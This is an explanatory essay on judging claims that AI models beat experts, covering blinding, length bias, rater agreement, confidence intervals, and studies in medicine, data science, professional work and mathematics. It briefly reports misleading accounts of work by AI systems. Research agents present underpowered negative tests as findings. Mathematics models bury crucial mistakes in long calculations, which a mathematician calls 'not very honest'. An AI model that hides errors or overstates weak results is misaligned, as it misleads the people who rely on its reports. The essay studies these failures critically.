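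Several experts should score every answer independently, and the same experts should score both sides. In the Doctorina study, the reviewers could see which system or physician had produced each answer. The team kept only one rating per answer, so nobody can calculate how much the reviewers agreed. Four other physicians later reviewed answers from general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and one of them handled 104 of the 150 cases. If that reviewer was lenient, all of these models look better compared with Doctorina than they should.

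After scoring each answer, judges should guess who wrote it. Guo and colleagues asked their judges to do this, and the judges were right in 697 of 864 ratings (81%), wrong in 12% and unsure in 8%. When they made a definite guess, five of the six judges were right at least 82% of the time, while the sixth did no better than chance. The study was therefore only nominally blinded, since most scores came from specialists who correctly believed they were reading a model's answer or a colleague's.

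This could have biased the scores in either direction, since a specialist may mark the model down out of resentment for the technology or mark it up after hearing how good it is. A correct guess doesn't always mean that the editor failed. Judges who pick out the model because its answers are more thorough have recognised its quality. It therefore helps to ask judges what they based their guesses on.

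Investigators can also look at the scores from judges who guessed an answer's source wrongly. If the model still scores higher when judges think a colleague wrote its answers, prejudice for or against machines is less likely to explain the lead. But this check is only partial, because the model answers that judges mistake for a physician's are probably unusual, perhaps the shortest.

### Length and style

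A model's answers can still be longer than the experts' after the formatting is removed. In the diabetes study, GPT-5.1 wrote 211 words on average and the specialists wrote 73. Length can raise people's confidence in an answer without making it more accurate, so investigators need a way to account for the difference.

Researchers can make the answers similar in length by giving both sides the same word limit. Guo and colleagues suggested that the specialists write 150 to 250 words but didn't require it. A strict minimum would have made the answers look more alike but forced the specialists to write in a way they normally don't, while a strict maximum of 73 words would have handicapped the model. The best limit is probably the one that applies in actual use, such as the space in a clinic's messaging system.

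Another method is to rewrite both answers in one format, for example as a recommendation, the reasons for it and any warnings. This hides most differences of style, but the format may have no place for the best part of an answer. A form with spaces for the drug and the dose but none for questions would leave out the advice to find out what caused the old bleed in Wachter's patient. The person or language model rewriting the answers may also correct a mistake without noticing, or turn "probably" into a firm statement. Someone who isn't judging the answers should check each new version against the original.

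The last method is to leave the answers unchanged and adjust the scores statistically for length, as the operators of Chatbot Arena did. Guo and colleagues included word count in their analysis and found no significant link between length and overall quality. Longer answers from the specialists scored lower for empathy. The researchers therefore found no evidence that length explained the difference between the model and the specialists.

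The lengths barely overlapped, however. One specialist averaged 191 words, so the other five averaged about 49. Any estimate of how specialists would score at the model's length therefore depends mostly on that one person.

Even with plenty of overlap, adjusting for length can remove credit for useful content, as it can on Chatbot Arena. Suppose the model's answers to the clot cases are 80 words longer because they list the symptoms that should send a patient straight back to hospital, and the judges prefer them because of that list. The adjustment attributes this preference to length and subtracts it, although the warning might save a life. The same subtraction would be right if the extra 80 words were padding, and word counts alone can't distinguish the two cases.

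Judges can mark which statements in each answer are useful, wrong or superfluous. The investigators should publish the scores both with and without adjusting for length. The unadjusted scores show which answer judges prefer as written, and the adjusted scores estimate which they would prefer if both were equally long.

### How far do the judges agree?

Guo and colleagues had three specialists score each answer from one to five on six qualities. They measured the specialists' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between specialists. It is 1 if the specialists agree perfectly and about 0 if their scores are unrelated.

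| Quality | Agreement, single judge | Agreement, average of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Actionability (clear next steps) | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Overall score | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The specialists agreed least about accuracy, the quality that matters most to the claim that a model knows more than experts. At this level of agreement, the hospital would need about 25 judges per answer for their average accuracy score to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common target. Agreement may have been low partly because most answers were similarly accurate, so there were few differences for the judges to agree on.

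This kind of disagreement doesn't favour either side, and averaging many answers can still reveal a difference, though it can't replace a ground truth.

### Why high ratings alone say little

In *AIPatient Arena*, each model played the doctor and questioned a simulated patient for up to 15 turns, then gave a diagnosis and a prescription. GPT-5 graded the consultations on eight dimensions by subtracting points for listed faults, such as repeating a question or ignoring an allergy. To check GPT-5's grading, Niu and colleagues recruited 20 medical experts to review 120 consultations by four older models: GPT-4o, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Qwen3 and MedGemma. The experts' median rating for each model on each dimension ranged from 4.20 to 4.95 out of five.

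These figures are the experts' ratings of how well the grader's verdicts matched their own judgement, according to the paper's methods section. An expert could give a five because GPT-5 had rightly rated a consultation as poor. The figures can be mistaken for high praise of the models, and the paper sometimes calls them "satisfaction" scores. The grader gave these four models average scores of only 2.63 to 2.87 for diagnosis across the main set of patients.

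The ratings would be weak evidence of superiority even if they did describe the consultations. No physician questioned the same simulated patients, so there is no physician score to compare with the models' scores. A model that scored 4.5 would be worse than physicians who scored 4.8 with the same judges, but better than physicians who scored 3.9. Each group of five experts also saw only one model's consultations, so MedGemma may have the highest ratings because its group was the most generous.

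*Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* put 22 patient questions about vascular disease and surgery to five chatbots. Such a study can show which chatbot to prefer, but because it compares models only with one another, the best of the five could still be worse than a nurse.

### How many judgements are there really?

Suppose the hospital's judges compare 100 pairs of answers and prefer the model's in 62. If every judgement is independent, the 95% interval for the model's true win rate is approximately

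p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed win rate, 0.62, and n is the number of judgements, 100. The interval runs from about 52% to 72%. It excludes 50%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the model's lead.

Now suppose that the 100 judgements come from five judges who each assessed the same 20 cases. If the model happens to give an excellent answer in one case, all five may prefer it, and their five votes contain much less information than votes on five different cases. The effective number of judgements is

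n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of judges per case and r is the correlation between their votes on the same case. If r is 0.5, this gives 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33. The interval widens to roughly 46% to 78%, which includes 50%. The judges still preferred the model 62 times out of 100, but the hospital can no longer rule out that the two sides are equally good.

| Cases | Judges per case | Judgements | Effective number | 95% interval for a 62% win rate |
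|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 52–72% |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 | 46–78% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 | 47–77% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 100 | 52–72% |

Adding judges soon stops helping, because votes on the same case are correlated. With 20 cases and a correlation of 0.5, the votes can never be worth more than 40 independent votes, however many people judge. Adding cases raises that limit. Having only one judge per case isn't ideal either, especially if the same person judges every case, because the result may then reflect that person's taste.

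The experts who write the answers are also a sample. In the diabetes study, six specialists wrote the 144 expert answers. A hospital that tests its model against six physicians learns how the model compares with those six, but the formula above doesn't include the uncertainty about how it compares with other physicians.

### Preferred, correct or no worse

A win rate measures preference, which can differ from correctness. Suppose the physicians choose a safe dose in all 100 clot cases and the model does so in only 90. In those 90 cases, the judges prefer the model's fuller explanation 60 times. In the other ten, they notice the model's dangerous dose eight times, but miss it twice and choose the model's answer. The model wins 62 of the 100 comparisons, even though its advice is more dangerous than the physicians'. The hospital should therefore score correctness against the ground truth and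 report it separately from the win rate.

The study design must also specify whether the test is for superiority or non-inferiority. Superiority requires the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy (model minus experts) to lie above zero. Non-inferiority only requires the interval to rule out the model being worse than the experts by more than a set margin.

Suppose a test has 400 cases. The model and the expert are both right in 264 and both wrong in 32, only the model is right in 56, and only the expert is right in 48. The model's accuracy is 80% and the expert's is 78%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points in the expert's favour to 7 in the model's. The interval includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that the model is superior. If the investigators had set a margin of 5 points, they could call the model non-inferior, because the interval excludes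 a deficit that large, but with a margin of 2 points they could not.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, since anyone who already knows that the interval ends at −3 can pick a margin of 4 so that the model passes. The choice requires medical judgment, because a margin of 5 points means accepting up to five more wrong answers per 100 patients, which may be tolerable for advice on dry skin but not on blood thinners.

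Finding "no significant difference" in a small study does not establish non-inferiority. With 40 cases instead of 400 and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −14 to +18 points, so the model could be much worse or much better than the expert. A hospital may need only non-inferiority if the model is also faster or available at night. But an expert who says the model is better than they are is making a stronger claim, which only a test of superiority can support.

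## What have comparisons with physicians found?

In April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* in *Science*. The paper reports six experiments comparing OpenAI's o1 models with physicians, five using written cases and one using the records of real emergency patients. Adam Rodman and Jonathan Chen, both senior authors, have drawn rather different conclusions about AI in medicine.

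### Emergency patients in Boston

The researchers randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital. They took each patient's record at three points: on arrival, after an emergency physician's first examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. A list counted as a success if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

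| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% (51 cases) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| First examination | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived, when the record contains the least information. By admission, the model was two cases ahead of the better physician, who was seven cases ahead of the other. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. Two physicians are also a very small sample of the profession.

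The judges could guess whether a person or a model had written each list, or answer "can't tell". One chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. Hindustan Times left this out and reported that one judge guessed right 15% of the time and the other 3%, which made them seem to do far worse than chance. The first judge guessed on only 16.4% of the lists and was right on 15.2%, or about 93% of those guesses, so some lists probably contained clues. Even so, the blinding worked much better than in the diabetes study, whose judges usually recognised the source.

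Kristen Panthagani, an emergency physician, objected that the two physicians were specialists in internal medicine. She argued that a test of emergency diagnosis should use people who practise emergency medicine. She also objected to the task, pointing out that an emergency physician's first aim is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, and that the final diagnosis can wait.

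Her first point fits the numbers fairly well. The model's lead nearly disappeared at admission, when internists take over patients, although everyone also had more information by then. One of the other experiments, which used 18 teaching cases, bears on her second point. Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of the diagnoses that a physician must not miss appeared in each first list. The model's median was 92%, not significantly better than that of the physicians or GPT-4, an older model.

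The researchers concede much of this. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are mostly about how urgent a case is, what treatment to give immediately and where the patient should go next. The model and the physicians both worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing the patient. The cases came from internal and emergency medicine, so they provide little evidence about other fields, such as surgery.

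The wording of the claim also became more cautious before publication. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The title and abstract in Science no longer contain the word "superhuman". The emergency results had barely changed (in the preprint, the model scored 65.8% at triage on 79 cases), so the change was mainly in interpretation.

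### Published puzzles and written reasoning

The New England Journal of Medicine regularly prints a difficult case that an expert works through in public before learning the answer. Researchers have tested diagnostic computers on these cases since the 1950s. The o1-preview model, an early version of o1, included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 78.3% of 143 such cases and ranked it first in 52%. Its training data might have included some of the solutions, but its success rate was 79.8% on cases from before that data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

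Several of the same researchers then built CaBot, a Harvard system based on OpenAI's o3 that writes the expert's full presentation for such a case. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (2025), Buckley and colleagues reported that o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 recent cases and did better than a group of 20 physicians. When physicians read unlabeled text by CaBot and by human experts, they misjudged the source in 46 of 62 trials and rated CaBot's text higher for quality. Images were harder for the models, and the best ones answered 67% of the journal's picture questions correctly.

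These puzzles tend to involve rare diseases with a definite diagnosis, and wide reading helps more with them than in an ordinary clinic. They are good evidence that a model can recall and combine more medical knowledge than most physicians can.

Another of the Science experiments used a ten-point scale to score how well the model and physicians documented their reasoning. The model got full marks for 78 of 80 answers, attending physicians for 28 of 80, and doctors in training for 16 of 72. Fluency could matter most in this experiment, because physicians may reason well but write down only part of their reasoning.

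The model's median score on six older, unpublished diagnostic cases was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using their normal references. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 41 percentage points, so the model narrowly missed the previous section's standard for superiority.

### Does a physician improve the model or make it worse?

A fifth experiment used five written cases about management rather than diagnosis. Reports of it often compare 86% for the model with 41% for physicians with AI and 34% for physicians with their usual references. The 86% comes from the preprint, and the published median is 89%. Readers can easily conclude from this comparison that physicians used the same model and scored less than half of what it scored alone.

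Brodeur and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves and took the physicians' scores from earlier studies of the same cases, in which the only model participants could use was the older GPT-4. The diagnostic cases have the same design, so both sets of scores can go in one table.

| Median score | Management, 5 cases | Diagnosis, 6 cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
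| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Physicians with usual references | 34% | 74% |

Comparing the table's two middle rows shows what a physician adds, because both involve the same model. On management, physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. On diagnosis, they scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone and only two points higher than physicians without it, which is some evidence that physicians can fail to benefit from a better adviser. The larger gap, between 89% and 41%, compares two generations of software, so it doesn't isolate the physician's contribution.

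It isn't clear from the medians why the physicians did so poorly with GPT-4. They may have rejected correct suggestions. They also wrote their own prompts, which may have been worse than the prepared prompt the researchers used when they gave the model each case. Training physicians to write better prompts would help with the second problem but not the first.

### Newer models in simulated consultations

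The o1 models date from 2024. The best available comparison for models current in the summer of 2026 is the Polish primary-care study of Doctorina. Six of its nine authors have ties to Doctorina's developer. As the previous section described, its reviewers weren't blinded and its physicians had no reference works. Nkansah and colleagues also ran four general models through the same 150 invented consultations, telling them only to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient.

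| | Correct first diagnosis | Choice of tests (0–100) | First treatment (0–100) | Treatment rated poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 | 20.7% |
| Eight physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 | 26.3% |

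The developer stood to gain from Doctorina's success and perhaps from a weak result for the physicians, but not from high scores for its rivals. The general models' lead over the physicians is therefore more interesting than Doctorina's, but it is uncertain because a different group of reviewers scored the general models more than two months later.

The models also differ a good deal from one another. Gemini's treatment plans scored about the same as the physicians', but 11.3% of them got the lowest rating, meaning the treatment was very likely to make the patient worse, compared with 6.0% of the physicians' plans. A physician's report that "AI" gives better advice may therefore be true of Opus but not of Gemini.

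Diagnostic accuracy is an incomplete measure of how well a system handles a case. In 23 cases, Doctorina named the disease correctly but chose tests or treatment that reviewers rated below "good". In 14 others, it named the wrong disease, but reviewers rated both its tests and its treatment good or excellent.

Doctorina outperformed physicians even on the most complex cases, where some people expect physicians to do better. Physicians' first diagnoses were correct 63.9% of the time on the simplest cases and 36.7% on the most complex, compared with 83.5% and 80.0% for Doctorina. Although the gap was wider on the most complex cases, there were only 15 of them, and the data are compatible with a gap that is the same at every level of complexity.

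### Fuller answers or more accurate ones?

In the diabetes study, GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4.37 out of five and the specialists' answers averaged 3.58. Guo and colleagues found the largest differences in empathy (4.37 against 3.30) and in how clearly the answers set out next steps (4.42 against 3.43). For clinical accuracy, the scores were 4.40 and 3.84.

Raters flagged a minor safety concern in 9.3% of ratings of the model's answers and 9.7% of ratings of the specialists'. They flagged a major one in 0.7% of each. The kinds of problems may have differed despite the similar rates, because 20 of the 23 written explanations concerned the model's answers. The developers had told the system not to recommend starting a medicine or changing a dose. The raters judged it better than the specialists at explaining glucose readings to patients, but the study did not test whether it could manage patients'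 treatment.

A Chinese study found a similar pattern in replies to messages patients sent after a consultation. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built Healink, a system that gives a language model the patient's prescriptions and history. Sixteen physicians scored replies to 85 real messages, most about children, from zero to three without knowing the replies' source. With GPT-5, Healink scored 2.49 for accuracy and 2.44 for completeness, compared with 2.28 and 2.05 for the physicians' original replies.

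Across the four models the team tried, the average lead was about 0.14 points for accuracy and 0.30 for completeness. The averages in the paper are slightly higher than its figures for the four models imply. The original physicians had been answering 40 to 60 such messages per shift. A physician with that workload leaves things out to save time, even though they may know them. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend the comparison because patients actually receive these replies.

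The defence is reasonable if a clinic wants to know which reply to send. It gives little support to the claim that a model knows more than a physician, because a rested physician with ten minutes per message might close most of the gap. Several authors work for Distinct Healthcare, the Shenzhen provider that took part in the project.

### Results that favour physicians

Some studies have found models less capable. Rao and colleagues (2026), a JAMA Network Open study that M3 Global Research cites alongside the one in Science, found 21 models weak at early differential diagnosis, which means listing the possible causes before test results arrive. This may be compatible with the Boston result, in which the model's lead was largest when patients first arrived, because a model can score well when its list only has to contain the right disease and badly when it has to include every disease a careful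 physician would consider. Physicians need the fuller list to decide which tests to order, and o1-preview had no clear advantage on must-not-miss diagnoses.

Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, compared medical answers by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models with answers by physicians and American health institutes. They conclude that no model surpassed physicians on "epistemic criteria", which include accuracy. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because they measured meaning by similarity to the expert's own text, so an answer that improved on the expert's would have lost marks. The models that scored best on this measure had merely reworded the expert's answer. Although the patients who took part were real, the paper describes its expert assessment as "simulated".

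The same study's result about style is more convincing. On a scale that estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs, the larger models' answers reached 17, the level of a university graduate, while the experts' answers were at about 12. The patients preferred the reworded versions for clarity and tone, so a model's fluent answers are not necessarily clear.

Older evidence was less favourable to models. Nkansah and colleagues cite a 2025 review that pooled 83 studies and found no detectable difference between AI and physicians in general, though AI did worse than expert physicians. The reviewers judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Nkansah and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which models did worse than physicians on cases from real patient data, and worse still when the models had to request the information step by step. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 also had to request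 their information, and they did well. Better models probably explain part of the change, but it is also easier to get information from an invented patient who answers briefly and truthfully than from a real hospital record.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with patients and professionals. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for grading the next reply, each worth positive or negative points. In total, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the reply's net points divided by the points available. If a conversation offers 20 points, a reply that earns 14 and loses 4 for a dangerous suggestion scores 50%.

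OpenAI's o3 had the best score when the benchmark was released, 60%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 46% in August 2025. OpenAI and its competitors have since released several more capable models, so these scores do not represent the models available in October 2026. A reply can lose points for omissions and still give sound advice, so a score of 46% does not mean that 46% of the replies were right.

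For HealthBench, OpenAI also asked some physicians to write replies themselves and others to improve replies that models had written. The second group improved the replies of models from September 2024, but could not improve those of models from April 2025. This is better evidence than the management cases that a physician may stop adding value, because these physicians started from the replies they had to beat. Its weaknesses are that OpenAI designed the test, physicians seldom write long chat replies at work, and grading against a list of criteria rewards thoroughness.

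### Patients who consult a model themselves

In February 2026, Nature Medicine published a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Almost 1,300 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems, then said what the cause might be and what kind of care they would seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

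The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The participants using the models often left out important facts, and they did not always recognise the right condition when a model mentioned it among several.

The result matters most for the public. A physician who consults a model knows that the colour of the sputum or the speed of onset may determine the diagnosis, and includes it without being asked. The physician can also reject implausible suggestions. The people in the trial could do neither, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a model gives a cardiologist good advice.

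Physicians who used GPT-4 on the six diagnostic cases also scored lower than the model alone, though by 16 points rather than 60. The models in the trial were from 2024, and a newer one might ask for the missing facts, as Doctorina and its competitors had to do in the Polish consultations.

### The dispute in JAMA

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay by the oncologist and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, the venture investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, they reviewed studies published since January 2024 and concluded that AI does better without a physician at five tasks: taking a medical history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They predict that by 2030 a model working alone will probably outperform physicians who use one. They also expect physicians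 to lose skills by relying on AI, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), answered that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments and that some contradicted the essay's conclusion. He also cited the February trial as evidence that most patients can't get the expert advice they need from a chatbot. He wants physicians to use these tools within care that a physician directs.

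Both sides have something to gain. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI and keeps physicians for prescriptions and complicated cases. The AMA speaks for physicians, and in a framework published that same August it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad accepts that the essay comes from people who profit from AI companies, but adds that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend.

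Whyte's complaint about simulations is largely correct, but the experiments still count as evidence. The Boston experiment used real records and its blinding worked. Nkansah and colleagues cite an earlier randomised, double-blind test in which a Google system diagnosed trained actors more accurately than primary-care physicians did. But these experiments included no patients whose treatment depended on the answer. In TheBlaze's *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (2026), an internist asks for placebo-controlled trials in several hospitals. A placebo makes little sense for a diagnosis, but trials could use random assignment and count deaths, complications and recoveries.

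He is also right that the studies conflict, partly because they test different tasks. Most recent results favour the models at diagnosing disease from a written file. Results for history-taking depend on who answers the questions, since models did well with actors and simulated patients, but ordinary people got little out of them. o1-preview chose the correct next test in 87.5% of 136 journal cases, but no physician attempted the same task. Of the five tasks, managing chronic disease has the weakest support. The diabetes system answered single written questions and was instructed not to advise on doses, while managing the disease means adjusting treatment over years.

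The February trial is a stronger argument against sending patients to a chatbot today than against the forecast for 2030. It tested members of the public with 2024 models that relied on them to volunteer the facts, while Emanuel and his co-authors have in mind a system built to question patients. Emanuel replies to critics that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the essay looks four years ahead. His reply is a fair defense of the forecast, and the jump from 42% to 89% on the management cases shows how fast a score can change. But the reply can't support the claim that AI is already better at all five tasks.

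Their most controversial claim is that a physician in the loop makes care worse. GPT-4's diagnostic scores and the HealthBench experiment give this some support, but GPT-4's management scores don't. Robert Wachter, whom the press counted among the critics, agrees that the physician sometimes makes the result worse. But an average can hide the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a physician who reviews its answers wrongly overrules six good ones but corrects four bad ones. The pair is then right in 88 cases and looks worse than the model alone. If the physician's six errors only led to unnecessary blood tests, while the model's four would have killed patients, the hospital should keep the physician.

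The disagreement has narrowed in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). Wachter agrees with Emanuel that AI will learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, which physicians long considered a human skill. He thinks the essay neglects what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment, and that patients will continue to value this work. He compares physicians to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Prasad doubts that this work requires today's specialists. He estimates that an oncologist spends perhaps 5% of the week on conversations about the end of life, and says a nurse could provide some of that comfort. Neither offers a measurement, and none of the comparisons with physicians covers this part of the job.

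A few trials in working clinics have reported results. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on almost 40,000 visits. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study suggests that a clinician with a model, even one from 2024, can make fewer mistakes than a clinician without one. The model did not treat any patients alone, so the study's results can't show whether Emanuel or Whyte is right.

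## What do tests in data analysis, mathematics and other professional work show?

A data analyst decides what to ask, chooses a measure and a method that fit the question, and then writes code to carry out the plan. A program can score the code by checking whether it produces the right number. The earlier decisions are much harder to score, and many benchmarks leave them out.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several benchmarks of this kind. MLE-Bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Kaggle's leaderboards record how people did on the same tasks, which makes the comparison with humans unusually good. CORE-Bench gives a system the code and data of a published study and asks it to reproduce the results. In both benchmarks, someone else has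 already chosen the question and the measure of success.

A shop deciding which customers should get a discount needs to know how much the discount would change each customer's behaviour. A model could top a competition leaderboard, with flawless code, by predicting who is likely to stop buying, but the customers most likely to leave may be the ones no discount would keep. Estimating the discount's effect requires different data, ideally from a trial that gave the discount to some customers at random.

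Scores for recent models are hard to interpret without human scores to compare them with. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, reports that Astra scored 40.9% on "Internal Data Science Tasks", compared with 34.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 30.5% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that models are improving at the tasks, but the announcement gives no score for human analysts, so we can't tell whether Astra is better than they are.

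### When the agent has to choose the method

Kirgis and colleagues tested the decisions that most benchmarks leave out. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, web access, extra computing power and $3,000 to spend on using the model to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who had submitted the original papers then marked the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

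The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality.

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, rejected them, and presented the negative results as findings.

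A small test often can't distinguish a useful method from a useless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method raises a program's accuracy from 70% to 75%. An agent tries the old method on 100 examples and the new one on another 100. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.063

or about six percentage points, which is more than the real improvement. The agent would find a statistically significant gain only about 12% of the time. To find one 80% of the time, it would need about 1,250 examples for each method. Every line of its code could be correct, and it would still usually conclude that the method had failed.

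The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. A poor harness is therefore less likely to explain the result, but models released since then might do better.

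The study also covers only two papers, whose authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The authors had spent months on the questions, and no human researcher tried to answer them in six days. The agents' work clearly fell short of a good conference paper, but a person's work might have too after only a week.

Blinded reviewers would not know that an AI had written a paper, but conference reviews are unreliable. In two NeurIPS experiments, two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

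Agents do much better when the measure of success is fixed. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents outperformed experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model. There, an agent could try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that improved the score. This fits George Hotz's report that models outdid him at graphics chip programs, whose speed anyone can measure. These results don't show that the same agents can decide what is worth measuring.

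### Work products from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed by OpenAI, tests models on a much wider range of professional work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Practitioners then compared a model's finished product with an expert's, without knowing which was which.

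Few benchmarks have such a relevant comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models of 2025 were approaching experts in the quality of their work and improving at a roughly steady rate. Models also did better when given more context, more time to reason or a better harness.

A year later, OpenAI introduced Astra with tests that are less useful for comparing the model with people. The announcement contains no GDPval score. Its section on professional work includes AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%, but it gives no score for a human professional.

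GDPval also examined whether a model could save time and money if an expert checked its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes an expert six hours and checking the model's version takes one. If the model's version is good enough half the time, and the expert starts again when it isn't, the average is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 hours. If it is good enough only 10% of the time, the average is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 hours, so using the model wastes time. The model saves time if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the expert would need alone. A model can therefore be worth using even when it is worse than the expert, but this calculation assumes that the expert notices every bad answer.

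The tasks are one-shot, so they leave out some of what professionals do. The model gets a written request with the relevant files and delivers one product. In practice, a client may ask a lawyer for a new contract when the old one already covers the problem. The lawyer finds this out by asking what went wrong, and might then advise the client not to pay for a new one. In a one-shot test, a model that drafts an excellent contract wins, because whoever wrote the task has already decided that a contract is the right product.

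The test also omits the work that follows delivery. An accountant may have to defend a forecast at a meeting, revise it when a supplier goes bankrupt and remember the reason for the change six months later. A pairwise comparison can show that a model's first forecast is better than the accountant's, but not whether the model could do this later work.

### New research problems in mathematics

The First Proof project tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians have already solved them but not published the solutions, so a model can't have learned the answers in training or look them up. Anyone could try the first batch of ten problems, in February 2026. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, estimated that the models together solved perhaps eight of them but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage", according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving,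 mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The magazine reported that models sometimes bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation, and Litt called them "not very honest".

The organisers ran the second batch themselves, giving four systems ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Every system had 24 hours and no human help. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and at least two specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions. A solution with errors could pass only if the referee was confident that a specialist could correct them and that nobody would need to check the corrections.

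Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives the total as six or seven because some solutions were borderline. The best system, ProofCouncil, also solved six or seven, compared with four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. ProofCouncil is a harness built around ChatGPT that can also query Claude and Gemini.

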